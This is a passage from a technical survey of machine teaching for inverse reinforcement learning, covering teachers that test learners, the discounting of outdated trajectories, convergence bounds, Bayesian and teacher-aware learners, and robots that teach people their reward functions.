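Researchers have been slow to run larger tests. Kamalaruban and colleagues named more complex environments as the next step in 2019. Zayanov and colleagues did the same in 2023, suggesting more states and a neural-network reward function. Yengera and colleagues trained neural-network learners on navigation grids, but used the version of their method that has no teacher. Troussard and colleagues trained a real robot on a person's demonstrations, presented in orders that did not depend on interaction between the person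 and the robot.

In the most recent work, Larian and colleagues criticise earlier teaching methods, including the 2019 and 2021 ones, for staying within a single environment. In their terms, the 40 roads count as one environment because they all share the same rules of movement. Their own experiments vary the environment but don't include a teacher that watches the learner, so they don't test whether such a teacher would do even better.

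## Teaching when the learner shows one trajectory per round

In the driving experiments, the blackbox teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues had 40 test runs for each demonstration it gave. Zayanov and colleagues ask how well a teacher can do with one. Each round of their framework has five steps:

1. The teacher picks a starting state for a test.
2. The learner produces one trajectory from that state.
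3. The teacher updates its estimate of the learner's reward and policy.
4. The teacher gives a demonstration.
5. The learner updates its own reward and policy.

Testing the learner with one trajectory per round can work because this teacher, unlike the blackbox teacher, assumes that the learner's reward is a weighted sum of features they can both observe. One drive along a grassy road then reveals something about every other road with grass, so the teacher has to estimate eight weights instead of separate behaviour on 40 roads. The teacher still doesn't know how the learner updates those weights.

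The teacher has to infer the reward behind the learner's trajectories, so it is an inverse reinforcement learner too. Its task is harder than the learner's because that reward changes after every demonstration.

Teaching ends when the learner's loss, the gap between its expected reward and the teacher's, falls below a threshold. The experimenters calculate this loss from the learner's actual policy. A real teacher couldn't do this, so it would need another way to decide when to stop.

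### Choosing where to test

Zayanov and colleagues pick the test road by adapting a method from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), in which a robot decides which demonstration to request from a person. The robot samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far. For each starting state, it calculates how much its current policy would lose under each sampled reward, then takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. This is the state's value at risk, and the robot requests a demonstration from the state where it is highest.

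Suppose the robot's policy would lose nothing on road A under 90% of the likely rewards, but 8 under the other 10%. On road B it would lose 2 under all of them. Road B has the higher average loss, but the value at risk is 8 on road A and 2 on road B, so the robot asks about road A. The robot also skips questions whose answers would make no difference. In one grid, it could not avoid a blue cell from certain states, so it asked about a yellow one.

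In the teaching version, the teacher asks the questions, and its estimate of the learner's policy replaces the robot's policy. The teacher samples 5,000 sets of weights whose absolute values add up to 24, about the total for the true reward. This total is usually too small for the simulated learner at first. The learner starts with eight random weights between −10 and 10, whose absolute values add up to 40 on average and to 24 or less only about 2% of the time. Most learners therefore start out acting less randomly than they would under a sampled reward with the same proportions.

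### Inferring a reward that keeps changing

Standard IRL treats all the trajectories as coming from one fixed policy, but the learner's policy changes as it is taught. Suppose the two-road learner has a weight of −2 on road A and a learning rate of 1. In every round, the teacher tests it on road A and then demonstrates there. The learner's chance of acting correctly rises from 12% at the first test to 86% at the tenth. A teacher that gives all ten tests equal weight will estimate 60% on average.

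Zayanov and colleagues therefore discount old trajectories. When the teacher judges how well some weights λ explain the learner's behaviour up to round k, it multiplies the log-likelihood of each trajectory by 0.4 for every round that has passed since:

log P(ξₖ | λ) + 0.4 log P(ξₖ₋₁ | λ) + 0.16 log P(ξₖ₋₂ | λ) + …

The multipliers add up to at most 1.67, so the teacher never has more evidence than 1.67 fresh trajectories would provide. On road A, the best-fitting weight reproduces the discounted share of correct actions. The next table shows how accurate that share would be at the tenth test, when the true value is 0.86. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation.

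| Multiplier per round | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0 (newest test only) | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A multiplier of 0.4 removes nearly all the bias but leaves a lot of noise, and 0.7 would do better in this case. The best value depends on how fast the learner changes. Zayanov and colleagues use 0.4 throughout and don't compare it with other values.

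The discounting affects only the choice of test road. To estimate the learner's reward, the teacher starts from its previous estimate and takes 100 gradient steps using only the newest trajectory. Older trajectories still affect the estimate only through the weights of features that don't appear in the newest one, because these steps leave those weights unchanged.

Taking many steps on one trajectory can make the teacher overconfident. If its estimate for road A is 0 and the learner acts correctly there once, 100 steps with a learning rate of 1 raise the estimate to 4.6, which implies that the learner acts correctly 99% of the time. One mistake in the next round would lower that to about 1%. A drive in the simulator involves nine choices, so the estimates should change less there. Zayanov and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to short trajectories and suggest including older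 trajectories with a lower weight.

Finally, the teacher puts its estimated policy into the difficulty ratio, treating the estimate as exact, and shows the demonstration with the highest score.

### How many rounds the teachers needed

Zayanov and colleagues ran the driving simulator 16 times, with new object positions and new starting weights for the learner each time. Every teacher except the random one chose its demonstrations by difficulty ratio. The table gives the averages they published in 2024 for the number of rounds before the learner's loss fell to each threshold.

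| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no tests | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Tests on random roads | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Unmodified value at risk and MCE-IRL | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Full algorithm | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

For scale, a driver who hit one pedestrian in every 20 trips, and otherwise drove perfectly, would have a loss of roughly 0.5.

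The unmodified methods, which give old trajectories full weight, did worse than random demonstrations at every threshold. They did well for the first six rounds, when they had few outdated trajectories, and then fell behind. This supports adapting the methods to a changing learner. But the unmodified teacher differs from the full algorithm both in how it chooses tests and in how it infers the reward, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

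Choosing the test road carefully rather than at random saved five rounds to reach a loss of 2 and six to reach a loss of 1, but only three out of 49 at the strictest threshold. The paper gives no margins of error for its averages, and with 16 runs a difference of three rounds could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over random demonstrations at that threshold came from having any estimate of the learner, since even tests on random roads cut the rounds from 96 to 49. The full algorithm still needed 70% more rounds than a teacher that knew the learner's policy.

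Counting only rounds favours the teachers that test. The random teacher uses one trajectory per round, while the full algorithm uses two, a test and a demonstration. If tests and demonstrations count equally, the full algorithm needs 16, 38 and 92 trajectories to reach the three thresholds and the random teacher needs 16, 36 and 96, so the advantage almost disappears. The algorithm is therefore worth using when watching the learner takes much less effort than demonstrating, as it may with a driving student who has to practise anyway.

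The simulated learner in this experiment used behavioural cloning, not IRL, despite the paper's title. The two are nearly equivalent on these roads, but on a task that needs planning, the teacher's IRL model might not fit a cloning learner.

### A simpler way to choose the test

Zayanov and colleagues first tried the framework in Zayanov's December 2022 master's thesis, using a sequential MCE-IRL learner. The thesis includes another way to choose the test road, which is to reuse the one from the last demonstration. The learner has probably just changed its weights for that road's features, so a test there should reveal the most about the change.

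This rule needs almost no computation. Its losses were slightly lower than those of value at risk throughout the 20 rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant in any round. The simple rule differed significantly in one round from a teacher that knew the learner's policy, while value at risk did in 12. The later paper doesn't include the simple rule, so there is no result for it at the stricter thresholds.

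The rule can trap the teacher in a loop. If the teacher begins by assuming that the learner already has the right weights, the first test corrects that assumption only for the features on one road. The teacher then demonstrates those features, tests the same road again, and never discovers the learner's other mistakes. In the thesis, the teacher avoids this by starting from the opposite assumption, that every weight has the wrong sign.

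The thesis separately used value at risk to study a driver whose policy stayed fixed, and this clearly worked better than testing the driver on random roads. The method therefore seems sound, and its small benefit late in teaching may be due more to changes in the learner.

### What a guarantee would have to bound

Zayanov and colleagues leave convergence an open question. Existing theory for the difficulty ratio doesn't answer it, because Yengera and colleagues assume in their analysis that the teacher sees the learner's policy exactly. They also state their convergence theorem only for IRL learners and leave cloning learners to future work.

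A guarantee would first have to show how much error the teacher can tolerate. Take an IRL learner under the conditions that gave the difficulty ratio a slower guarantee without richness. Let κ be the highest log ratio among the available demonstrations, and suppose each of the teacher's estimated log ratios is wrong by at most e. The demonstration it picks then has a true log ratio of at least κ − 2e. With a learning rate of η and feature totals no longer than L, the squared distance to the target weights falls by at least

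2η (κ − 2e) − 4η²L²

This is positive only while κ is greater than 2e + 2ηL². Below that level, the teacher can no longer be sure its choice helps, no matter how many rounds it teaches.

The guarantee would then have to bound e, which is difficult because the teacher needs several trajectories for an accurate estimate and the learner changes while it collects them. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, analyse this trade-off for an observer watching an agent learn by trial and error. The observer pools n consecutive trajectories of H steps each and fits a single policy to them. If the agent's policy changes by at most ω between trajectories, measured by total variation distance, the expected squared error of the fitted policy is, with high probability, at most

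4γ (n − 1) ω / (1 − γ) + 4 log(N / δ) / (nH) + 2ω² (n − 1)²

N is the number of policies the observer considers, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The middle term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the observer pools more trajectories. The other two terms come from the agent's changes and grow with n.

With γ = 0.9, H = 10, log(N/δ) = 10 and ω = 0.001, pooling about ten trajectories gives the best bound on the squared error, 0.72. If the agent changes ten times as fast, the best pool shrinks to three trajectories and the bound rises to about 2, which is useless because the squared error can never exceed 1.

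A teacher also aims for fast change, but better demonstrations move the learner further and so make earlier tests outdated sooner. A lower learning rate would slow the learner's change, but a slower learner needs more demonstrations, and in the bound above the agent must change about four times as slowly to halve the squared error. Sivakumar and colleagues also treat the successive policies as independent, but in teaching a wrong estimate leads to a poorly chosen demonstration, which affects the policy the teacher must estimate next.

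The learner's speed also changes during teaching. In the road A example, its chance of acting correctly rises by 13 percentage points between the first two tests but by only 2 between the last two. A teacher should therefore use more of its old evidence as the learner's behavior changes more slowly. A fixed multiplier of 0.4 discards that evidence at the same rate throughout, which might explain why careful testing saved so little at the strictest threshold.

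The teacher could also discount old tests more selectively. Zayanov and colleagues point out that a demonstration in one part of an environment may not affect behaviour elsewhere. For example, a demonstration on road A doesn't change the learner's weight for road B, so an old test on road B is as informative as a new one.

The teacher could go further and model the learning itself. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator who was still learning a small grid task, and an observer who had to identify its reward from 25 possibilities. After 181 trajectories, an observer that assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer that modelled the learning typically reached 20% or more, even with a moderately wrong setting for the learning algorithm. The demonstrator's true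 reward stayed the same, whereas a taught learner's reward estimate keeps changing. But a teacher has an advantage that this observer lacked, because it knows every demonstration the learner has received. It could guess a learning rate, predict how its last demonstration changed the learner's weights, and use the next test to correct the prediction. None of the teachers that Zayanov and colleagues tested does this.

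## Bayesian, teacher-aware and human learners

The sequential MCE-IRL learner keeps one estimate of the reward and adjusts it slightly after each demonstration. It does not compare alternative explanations for the demonstrations, or infer anything from the teacher's choice of one demonstration over another. People can do both, and researchers have built learners that do one or the other.

### Tracking a belief over rewards

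A Bayesian learner gives every candidate reward a probability, and these probabilities together make up its belief. If b(λ) is the probability of weights λ before a demonstration ξ, the probability afterwards is

b′(λ) = b(λ) P(ξ | λ) / P̄(ξ)

P(ξ | λ) is the chance that someone with weights λ would take the demonstrated actions. P̄(ξ) is the average of that chance over all the candidates, weighted by the learner's belief.

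A teacher that knows the belief can calculate b′(λ*) for every available demonstration and show the one that makes the true weights most probable. Ho and colleagues describe a teacher that instead picks each demonstration with probability proportional to b′(λ*) raised to a power α, so it chooses uniformly at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the best option when α is large.

Suppose the two-road learner considers only two candidates. With weights (2, 2), both grass and pedestrians matter, and with weights (0, 2), only pedestrians do. The first is the true one, but the learner starts by giving each a probability of 0.50. On road B, both candidates predict the right action with probability 0.88, so a demonstration there leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged. On road A, the true candidate predicts the right action with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.50, so a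 demonstration raises the true candidate's probability to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. A teacher with α = 1 would show road A 56% of the time, and one with α = 10 would show it 92% of the time. A second demonstration on road A raises the true candidate's probability to 0.76, and five raise it to 0.94.

This teacher is a close relative of the difficulty-ratio teacher. Dividing both sides of the update by b(λ*) gives

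b′(λ*) / b(λ*) = P(ξ | λ*) / P̄(ξ)

The best demonstration is therefore the one with the highest ratio on the right. This ratio is the difficulty ratio for a teacher that follows the soft policy for λ*, except that it uses an average over the learner's belief instead of the learner's single policy.

When people teach, they seem to consider what an observer believes. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner the goal took the path that best ruled out the other goals in 1.82 of every three relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. The second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. People who were teaching made detours across several safe colours and sometimes looped between them, which a teacher running its most efficient policy would never do.

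### Robots that teach people

In a series of studies at Carnegie Mellon University, people learn a robot's reward function. An engineer certifying a delivery robot, for example, needs to predict when it will take a longer route to avoid mud. The participants know which features matter but have to infer their weights.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) models the person's belief as a region of possible reward weights. The robot samples weights from this region and works out which route a person with those weights would expect. It then shows the demonstration that shrinks the region most. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the person can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. The person might now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour, so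 a good second demonstration has the robot drive through mud to avoid a longer detour.

This robot never checks whether the person drew the right conclusion. In a study with 216 participants, its demonstrations raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. Their model assumes that people simply accumulate constraints, and in it the demonstrations in every group narrowed the weights to a region of the same size. The differences in test scores therefore suggest that this assumption is wrong.

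*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the lesson. The robot represents the person's belief with a particle filter, a large set of sampled weight vectors, each with a probability. Each demonstration produces half-space constraints. Weights that satisfy a constraint keep their relative probabilities, while those that violate it lose more probability the further they are from the boundary. The filter doesn't discard these weights outright, so it can recover when a person fails a test on something the robot had treated as learned.

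After each group of related demonstrations, the robot asks the person to predict its route on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct route and updates its model. It then gives a demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests the person again.

The 204 participants in the analysis formed three equal groups. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group. Lost reward is the difference in reward between the best route and the one the participant predicted.

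| Group | What the robot did | Average lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Fixed demonstrations | 0.42 |
| Partial | Fixed demonstrations, with tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full | Tests, corrections and further demonstrations chosen to fit the mistakes | 0.24 |

The full group lost 43% less reward than the open group, and most of the gain came from the harder task, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The partial group did not differ significantly from either group. Its average suggests that practice with corrections may account for much of the improvement, so the study is better evidence for testing people than for adapting the demonstrations to them. Adding a group that received the same mix of tests and extra demonstrations, but chosen for somebody else's mistakes, would separate the effect of practice from the effect of adaptation. People's ratings of their own understanding did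 not differ between the groups, so a robot could not have asked people whether they understood instead of testing them.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) kept the demonstrations fixed and varied the tests. Some participants had to explain their predictions, and others had to correct a wrong route and explain the error. None of the six hypotheses was supported, but with 39 participants in three groups, the study could have detected only large effects. The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about features and their costs, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. The 15 also predicted the robot's behavior better than most of the others. IRL therefore seems a reasonable rough model of how people learn from a robot, although talking about costs is very different from updating a belief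 as the particle filter does.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022) also found that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to understand an agent accurately, and that people prefer it. Their system lets people request particular demonstrations. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies machine teaching to groups of people instead of single learners.

### Learning from what the teacher leaves out

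If a driving instructor could have chosen any of 20 exercises and picked parking, the student learns something from the other 19 as well. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a gradient learner that uses this information. In each round both sides see a batch of candidate examples. The learner reports its output on each one, and the teacher picks an example with Liu and colleagues' surrogate rule. The learner takes its ordinary gradient step and then a second one:

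λ ← λ − 2βη² ( g − ḡ )

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the chosen example, and ḡ is the average gradient over all the candidates, weighted by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to choose each one. The number β measures how reliably the learner expects the teacher to pick the most helpful candidate.

Suppose the two-road learner has weights (0, 1), η and β are both 1, and the teacher chooses road A over road B. The ordinary step takes the weights to (0.50, 1), and the second step takes them to (0.83, 0.77). The pedestrian weight falls because a teacher who wanted it much higher might have shown road B. For a target of (2.2, 2.2) that inference is wrong, but the second step raises the grass weight by more than it lowers the pedestrian weight, and the learner ends up 1.98 from the target instead of 2.08. The second step also lets the teacher lower a weight, which no demonstration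 on these roads can do for an ordinary learner.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a single round, the teacher-aware learner gets at least as close to the target as an ordinary one. They assume that the loss is convex, gradients are bounded, β is large enough, and the learner's own estimate also ranks the chosen example highest. They also assume that the difference between the chosen example's gradient and the runner-up's points in the right direction. If teaching monotonicity also holds and each batch closely represents the whole pool, they show that over many rounds the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the ordinary one, up to a small error.

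"No more slowly" is a weak guarantee, and the condition on β makes it weaker. As β grows, the learner becomes certain that the teacher would choose the top candidate, so ḡ approaches g and the second step vanishes. In the two-roads example, the length of that step is 0.40 when β = 1 and 0.0001 when β = 50. A learner could therefore satisfy the theorem while behaving almost exactly like an ordinary one. The convexity assumption is also doubtful for IRL from single state-action pairs, because the value of the next state enters the loss with a minus sign.

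The evidence for a real speed-up therefore comes from experiments. On 8 × 8 grids with a separate reward in each cell, the teacher-aware learner clearly beat an ordinary learner with the same teacher. It kept its advantage when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had rejected. But Yuan and colleagues gave both learners a learning rate of 0.001 and set β to 25,000 in this task, which makes the multiplier on the second step 50 times the learning rate. They did not test an ordinary learner with a larger learning rate, which might have closed some of the gap.

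Twenty university students also taught both kinds of learner on 5 × 5 grids, choosing one of ten arrows in each round. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every measure, even though the students had never seen the rule it assumed they were following.

The advantage disappeared when a program picked the arrows at random, and the results became much more variable. To see why, suppose the two-road learner has weights (2, 0), so it avoids grass but is indifferent to pedestrians, and road A comes up by chance. An ordinary learner would keep its pedestrian weight at 0. The teacher-aware learner infers that pedestrians need no further attention and lowers the weight to −0.43, which raises its chance of a mistake on road B from 50% to 61%. Melo and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the teacher is wrong about the learner.

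A deliberately unhelpful teacher does less damage if the learner knows the teacher is unhelpful. When the teacher always chose the least useful example and Yuan and colleagues made β negative, the learner still improved steadily, while an ordinary learner barely learned.

### A learner that shapes what it sees

In all these cases the teacher decides what the learner observes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) gives the learner much of that control. A person and a learning agent act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. At the start of each episode the agent commits to a policy, and the person then chooses the best response. In one task the agent unlocks doors in a maze, and the person moves a cart through them to collect rewards. The agent's choice of doors determines which routes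 the person can take, and so what the agent can learn about the reward from the person's choices.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, if the agent can create any transition probabilities and the person responds optimally, the agent has a policy that reveals the reward from a single response. Only the scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them remain unknown, and this ambiguity is harmless.

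A single response can reveal so much only if the environment contains exact ties. A strict preference rules out a half-space and leaves a range of possible rewards. But suppose three states have rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1. A person should be indifferent between the middle state and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst. If they face this choice in two places and take the middle state in one and the lottery in the other, the middle reward must be exactly 0.3. The agent would have to know the reward already to set up the right lottery, so the result is more useful for checking a guess than for finding the reward.

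The practical algorithm therefore has weaker requirements. After each episode, it picks a reward at random from those consistent with every response so far and commits to the best policy for that reward. Its average loss per episode converges to zero if the person breaks ties at random and any reward that leads to bad cooperation also predicts a response the person might not give. In the maze and in randomly generated tasks, the agent's loss fell within a few episodes to well below that of an agent that had seen only the response to its first policy. With an imperfect partner, more trajectories in the same environment helped, but trajectories in new environments helped more.

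Larian and colleagues class this as work within a single environment. But each new agent policy changes the transition probabilities the person must plan for, so it has much the same effect as their own method of teaching across several environments.

### A learner that corrects its teacher

A learner can also help by telling the teacher what it already knows. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, where several teachers take turns ranking pairs of trajectories, such messages recovered part of the time lost to outdated information. Their August 2026 paper also explains the loss by measuring teaching in bits. A pair that rules out a share V of the learner's belief provides −log₂(1 − V) bits, so ruling out half provides one bit and ruling out three quarters provides two. A learner that picks its own question cannot expect more than one bit because it does not know the answer, but a teacher that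 knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out more than half of the learner's belief.

If a teacher has missed D bits of what others taught, a pair that it expects to give the learner b bits may give as few as b − D. A message from the learner reduces D by the number of missing bits it gives the teacher. This accounting is exact only when answers contain no errors and the learner discards every reward that conflicts with them.

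The learner has to choose its message based on what the teacher currently believes. In simulations with 20 or more features, a plain summary of the learner's average belief did no better than sending no message, because it mostly ruled out possibilities the teacher had already ruled out.

The benefit was smaller with human teachers. In one study, 101 participants each taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a program whose lessons they could not see. Targeted messages improved the robot's final agreement with the true reward by 0.30 standard deviations of the individual differences compared with no messages, and by 0.24 compared with plain summaries. If those differences are roughly normal, about 62% of people would do better with targeted messages than with none. The final agreement also reflects what the program taught. When Mirenzi and Admoni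 counted only the improvement during the participants' own turns, targeted messages still did better than no messages, but their advantage over plain summaries was not significant.

### What carries over from the gradient learner

The argument for planning a whole lesson in advance also applies to a Bayesian learner, because its update is deterministic. The order of a given set of demonstrations doesn't affect its final belief, because the learner only multiplies probabilities. Neither point holds for people, whose starting beliefs and learning rules the teacher has to guess.

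A belief-tracking teacher that knows the learner's features also avoids getting stuck on road D, where the learner cannot tell the right action from the wrong one. On that road, every candidate reward gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5, so the demonstration leaves the belief unchanged. The teacher therefore prefers any road that would change it.

Fast convergence depends on the candidates. With only the two candidates above, each demonstration on road A multiplies the odds in favour of the true one by 1.76. Nine demonstrations bring the false candidate's probability below 1%, and 13 bring it below 0.1%. This is the logarithmic growth in the number of demonstrations expected from the theory of the omniscient teacher.

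If the weights can take a continuous range of values, a Bayesian learner slows down as the gradient learner does. Suppose the learner's initial belief about the weight on road A is a standard normal distribution, and the teacher always acts correctly. After n demonstrations, the most probable weight satisfies λ = n (1 − σ(λ)). A learner that acts on this weight needs 22 demonstrations to reduce its chance of a mistake to 10%, 460 to reach 1% and about 6,900 to reach 0.1%. Bayesian updating does not prevent the slowdown, because the weights must still grow without limit for the chance of a mistake to approach zero.
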